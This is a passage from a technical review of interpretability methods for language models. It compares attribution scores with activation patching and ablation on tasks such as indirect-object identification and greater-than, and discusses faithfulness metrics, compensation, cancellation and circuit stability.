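where $x_1$ is the original prompt and $x_0$ is the contrasting one. Suppose $M$ is the probability of singular verbs minus that of plural verbs. If it is 0.70 on "The book on the table" and −0.50 on "The books on the table", and the circuit gives 0.58 on the first prompt, faithfulness is 1.08 / 1.20 = 0.90. Unfaithfulness is the distance from 1, here 0.10.

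Haklay and colleagues use a simpler ratio, called soft faithfulness, which divides the circuit's $M$ by the model's without subtracting the contrasting value. The same circuit would score 0.58 / 0.70 = 0.83. They also report hard faithfulness, which is 1 if the circuit predicts the same next token as the model and 0 otherwise. Published faithfulness values are comparable only if they were computed using the same definition.

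A faithfulness ratio near 1 shows that a circuit is sufficient for the measured behaviour, but not that all of its connections are necessary. The full graph has a faithfulness of 1 by definition, so the ratio means little unless one also knows the circuit's size. The ratio can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out heads that make the answer less likely.

### Unnatural inputs

An intervention can change the output because it removed something important, or because it put the model in a state it never reaches on real text. Damaged text can also make some predictions more likely. When Chen and colleagues sampled ordinary sentences for their deletion test, two thirds of the predicted tokens were newlines and punctuation, which became more likely as the context disappeared. Deleting an important word would have seemed to help the prediction, so they kept only sentences in which the model predicted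 a content word with a probability of at least 0.1.

Interventions can also give a model unnatural internal values. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) studied steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to make it perform a chosen task. The vectors for a Qwen and a Llama model were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical difference between the activations on prompts with correct and shuffled examples of the task. At full length, they produced 54% and 82% of the effect of patching the correct activations into all the remaining layers, but they produced less than 2% when shortened to the length of that typical difference. An intervention can therefore change an answer reliably without reproducing the internal change that normally leads to it.

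Patching from a contrasting prompt uses values the model actually computes. But the patched vector is then combined with vectors from a different run, and that combination may never occur naturally. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library, includes a check that measures how far a patched activation lies from the usual range and flags large deviations.

### Random sets of equal size

Cutting 195 connections might harm a model no matter which ones are cut, so Manvi and Tajreen, who select connections by attention weight times value norm, compared each selected set with ten random sets of the same size. On prompts like the one about Mary and John, cutting the selected connections in GPT-2 Small lowered the logit difference between the two names by 5.30, while random cuts lowered it by 0.13. On repeated patterns in GPT-2 Medium, cutting the selected set lowered the correct token's logit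 by 1.51 on average, while random cuts had no effect. In 19 of 100 prompts, however, cutting the selected set did no more damage than random cuts.

The control is weaker than it looks because most attention weights are close to zero. A random set therefore carries little attention, and cutting it would do little harm even if the high-scoring connections were merely strong and irrelevant to the task. Manvi and Tajreen point out this problem, but they didn't run a fairer control, which would use random sets that carry the same total attention as the high-scoring set.

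Shih and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to track a changing state through a series of moves. They then edited one hidden bit of the state inside the model and measured how much more often the model's next step followed the edited state than the original one. On new data this difference was about 0.78. Cutting four chosen attention connections together reduced it by 0.532, while cutting 1,000 random sets of four from the same 32 candidates reduced it by a median of 0.055.

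The chosen set did more damage than 99.6% of the random sets, and more than 99.0% of random sets with the same mix of connection types, which had a median of 0.093. However, the researchers found the four connections by cutting candidates one at a time, not by attribution. The result confirms that the selection holds up on new data, and the experiment is a good model for testing attribution scores, but it isn't evidence for any particular score.

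### The indirect-object circuit

Most comparisons between attribution and patching use the Mary and John task, called indirect object identification because the model must name the person who receives the drink. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues found a 26-head circuit for this task in GPT-2 small. They used path patching, which replaces the value on one connection with its value on a contrasting prompt.

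Chen and colleagues summarize the circuit's main steps:

- Previous-token heads provide information that induction heads use in their keys.
- Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before.
- S-inhibition heads read this signal at the second "John" and change the queries of the name-mover heads.
- Name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the end of the sentence.

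The contrasting prompts use three different names instead of repeating one. The circuit specifies whether a connection works through queries, keys or values, so it allows a more detailed test of an attribution method than a list of important heads would.

### Information Flow Routes against patching

Ferrando and Voita counted how often each GPT-2 head had at least one connection in the routes for this task. Patching had already found most of the heads that appeared often. Several others appeared in the routes for nearly every prompt but weren't in the known circuit.

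Those generic heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the frequencies for prompts with three different names. Previous-token heads also largely cancelled out, because both kinds of prompt used them. The subtraction thus separated the task-specific heads from those that help with almost any text. OPT-125M, which has the same number of layers and heads, had similar routes.

Ferrando and Voita's method processed 50 examples in about 5 seconds, compared with a published figure of 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated method based on patching. That is roughly 100 times faster, though the two figures come from separate experiments. Ferrando and Voita's method doesn't measure what happens when a connection changes. Its agreement with the known circuit is evidence that it finds relevant heads, but they didn't cut the connections to check.

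The second task was completing "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. The original patching study had used contrasting prompts whose first year ended in 01. With these prompts, the heads important for the task were important in both conditions, so subtracting their importance in one condition from their importance in the other didn't single them out. When the first year in the contrasting prompts ended in 00 instead, the known "greater-than" heads became less important in that condition, and the subtraction singled them out.

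Ferrando and Voita explain that a year ending in 01 still requires a comparison, since 00 would be a wrong answer. They conclude that patching is fragile because its results depend on a person's choice of template. Their explanation seems incomplete, because a year ending in 00 also rules out an ending, 00 itself. They also compared their own attribution scores in the two conditions and didn't repeat the patching with 00. The result shows that a contrasting prompt can leave much of the task in place, but this is a problem for any method that relies on the contrast, including theirs.

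### UNPACK against ablation and known circuits

Chen and colleagues tested UNPACK's interaction scores in five Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For attention, the score measures how unevenly a component's output changes a later head's attention scores across source tokens, so a component that raised them all equally would score zero. For feed-forward blocks, it measures the length of the vector the component adds to the neurons' inputs. The researchers summed these scores over all later heads or blocks and over 1,000 texts.

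They then removed a component's vector from the inputs of all later attention blocks, or of all later feed-forward blocks, and measured how much worse the model predicted new text. Within layers, the average rank correlations between a component's score and the drop in prediction quality were 0.72–0.86 for attention blocks and 0.86–0.96 for feed-forward blocks. Comparing components from the same layer matters because an early component can affect more of the model than a late one.

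These correlations are high, but each layer contributed only about five components, chosen to cover the range of scores. Components with widely spread scores are easier to rank correctly than components with similar scores. The test also used total scores over many texts, so it did not check the credit that UNPACK passes back from a single prediction.

UNPACK traced backward from heads in the indirect-object circuit and ranked the earlier heads that fed them, excluding the model's first layer (layer 0). Over 100 prompts, the leading S-inhibition head had a median rank of 1 in the name movers' query branch and appeared in every trace. In the key branch, its median rank was 10 and it appeared in only 48% of traces. Duplicate-token heads ranked first among the inputs to the S-inhibition heads' values, and previous-token heads ranked third among the inputs to the induction heads' keys. UNPACK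 therefore recovered both which heads were connected and whether they were connected through queries, keys or values.

Support was weaker on the greater-than task. Chen and colleagues found that the components identified in the earlier patching study ranked near the top when layer 0 was excluded, but they counted only the highest-ranked member of each group. For example, one of the six heads said to feed one feed-forward block ranked second among 60 components, while another ranked 31st. The best of six randomly chosen components would rank about 9th on average, so second place is better than chance but doesn't confirm the whole group.

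Including layer 0 changes the rankings because its heads receive a lot of credit on every prompt. Among the heads feeding the name movers, the five strongest in layer 0 each received about 9–13% of the credit, compared with 1.5% for the strongest S-inhibition head. Replacing the repeated name with a third name lowered that S-inhibition head's share to 0.6%, while the top layer-0 head's share stayed at about 13%. Ranked by credit alone, the layer-0 head would look far more important to the task than the S-inhibition head.

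### Why contribution and causal effect differ

One reason is redundancy. When either of two heads is enough for the right answer, ablating one has no effect unless the other is ablated too. A matched control prompt can show that both heads respond to the task, but only ablating them together shows that the model needs at least one of them.

Cutting connections one at a time can understate their importance. When the four connections that Shih and colleagues identified were cut separately, the measured effect fell by 0.212, 0.113, 0.078 and 0.069, a total of 0.472. Cutting all four together lowered it by 0.532. Separate tests would rank the layer 23 connection last, at 0.069, but leaving it out of the joint cut reduced that cut's effect by 0.258.

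**Compensation** occurs when other components change their behaviour after an intervention, as when backup heads take over from an ablated name-copying head. Ablating the backup heads as well, or holding the later heads at their original outputs, would reveal the copying head's full contribution. A control prompt can't reveal the compensation, because the backup heads respond only when the copying head fails.

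Nadaf studied two reward models, which score responses during the training of other models. He compared each block's direct contribution to the reward with the effect of patching that block. The two measures disagreed, with a rank correlation that averaged −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other. In one example, the last feed-forward block contributed the most, at 5.60, but patching it had almost no effect, while patching the first feed-forward block changed the reward by 30.31. Nadaf suggests that compensation explains the disagreement.

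Nadaf didn't test whether other paths compensated, and the comparison used only three response pairs per model. Part of the gap also has a simpler explanation. His attribution scores include only what a block writes directly to the final token, while his patches replace the block's output at every position, so patching an early block changes the input to nearly everything after it. The low correlations are a good reason not to treat direct contributions as total effects, but they don't show that attribution fails when both methods measure the same path.

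Cancellation can make individually important connections unimportant as a group. If one head adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, cutting either changes the logit by 3, while cutting both leaves it unchanged. A joint ablation alone would hide both effects, so researchers have to compare it with the single ablations. A control prompt helps only if the task affects one head more than the other.

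Averaging scores across positions can create the same problem. A connection with an effect of 100 at one position and −100 at another averages to zero. Haklay and colleagues ranked connections for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small twice, once by the sum of signed scores across positions and once by the sum of absolute values. Of the top 1% of connections, 17.1% differed between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when they used the same rule on different data. Scoring positions separately avoids this cancellation. On the greater-than task, it also produced circuits with similar faithfulness and far fewer connections.

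Finally, a contribution can act like a **constant**, as most of the credit assigned to layer 0 seems to. A matched control prompt is the right test for this, because a constant contribution remains when the task is removed from the prompt. Joint ablation wouldn't distinguish a constant contribution from a task-specific one, since removing either can damage the prediction. Even a component that is active on every prompt can be indispensable. In every Pythia model, cutting the embeddings off from the later feed-forward blocks raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by more than 1,000.

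Comparing attribution scores with those from a control prompt can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues' circuit includes two duplicate-token heads in layer 0, and both still appeared in the traces when no name was repeated. One head's share of the credit reaching the S-inhibition heads rose from 10.8% to 14.7%. Discarding every component whose credit stayed high would remove this head, although patching had placed it in the circuit. When no name is repeated, the head may write a different message of similar size, which a total credit score wouldn't show.

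### How stable the circuits are

A circuit can pass an intervention test and still depend on the examples used to find it. Wu and colleagues studied this in GPT-2 and Pythia models on verb agreement, indirect object and greater-than tasks.

They first repeated the search on four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same dataset. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits shared by the number found in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each, with 50 in common, would score 50 / 150 = 0.33. Conductance gave overlaps at least as high as integrated gradients did, so some of the variation between samples comes from the scoring method and can be avoided.

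Rephrasing the prompts changed the circuits more. In GPT-2 small, the verb-agreement templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between the groups, even though they were large enough to bring average unfaithfulness below 0.2. Circuits also differed between templates on the other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

Wu and colleagues conclude that models use different circuits for different wordings of a task, so a complete circuit for the task may be impossible to find. In one case, patching a circuit should have made the model favour plural verbs, but on another sentence it made the model favour singular ones. Low overlap doesn't prove that two circuits work differently, though, since different sets of connections could reproduce the same behaviour if some connections are redundant. Running the circuit found for each wording on the other wordings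 would be a more direct test.

They also examined models trained to have few nonzero weights, hoping that these would reuse one circuit for all templates. Overlap increased between templates but also between different tasks, so the models may simply have had fewer components to use.

Faithfulness also varied greatly from one prompt to another, but Wu and colleagues consider most of this variation harmless. It arises because unfaithfulness depends on the circuit's effect divided by the whole model's effect, and this ratio can become very large when the whole model's effect is small. Suppose patching the whole model changes the output measure by 0.01 and patching the circuit changes it by 0.11. The gap is only 0.10, but unfaithfulness is |1 − 11| = 10. On a prompt where the whole model's change is 0.80 and the circuit's is 0.60, the gap is twice as large, but unfaithfulness is only 0.25.

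In one verb-agreement sentence, unfaithfulness was 0.267 with 31 connections and rose to about 80 with a larger circuit. Across sentences, extreme values usually occurred where the full model's behaviour barely changed between the two prompts. The unnormalized gap tended to be larger where the behaviour changed more. Wu and colleagues found that when the behaviour changes strongly, it is mainly because a few top connections contribute more, so a circuit of fixed size captures a greater share of the change. Reporting the gap alongside the ratio makes it easy to recognize extreme ratios that occur where the behaviour barely changed.

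### Attribution or patching

The case for attribution is partly practical. Ferrando and Voita emphasize that it works on any text, needs no specially written contrasting text, and scores every connection in one run. Patching connections one at a time takes a lot of compute, and testing them jointly takes far more, since five million connections form about 12.5 trillion pairs. Researchers therefore need a less compute-intensive way to choose which groups to test. The correlations with ablation in Pythia, and RIFT's success at predicting the effects of token replacements, show that scores from a single run can help with this choice.

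The argument for patching is that it measures the effects that causal claims describe. Nadaf recommends attribution for exploration but not as a substitute for intervention, and Chen and colleagues describe contribution as a complement to intervention. Their layer-0 results support this view, since they needed control prompts to tell task-specific credit from credit that appears everywhere.

Patching depends on a contrasting prompt, but this is a weaker objection than Ferrando and Voita suggest. Comparing 1741 with 1701 tests something different from comparing it with 1700, so the results can differ without either being wrong. The dependence is a bigger problem when no good contrast exists. Chen and colleagues found no suitable control for the greater-than task, so they couldn't tell which high-scoring components were specific to that task. Ablation, which Kervadec and colleagues used in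 their tests on Wikipedia passages, doesn't need a contrast, but it may put the model in unnatural states.
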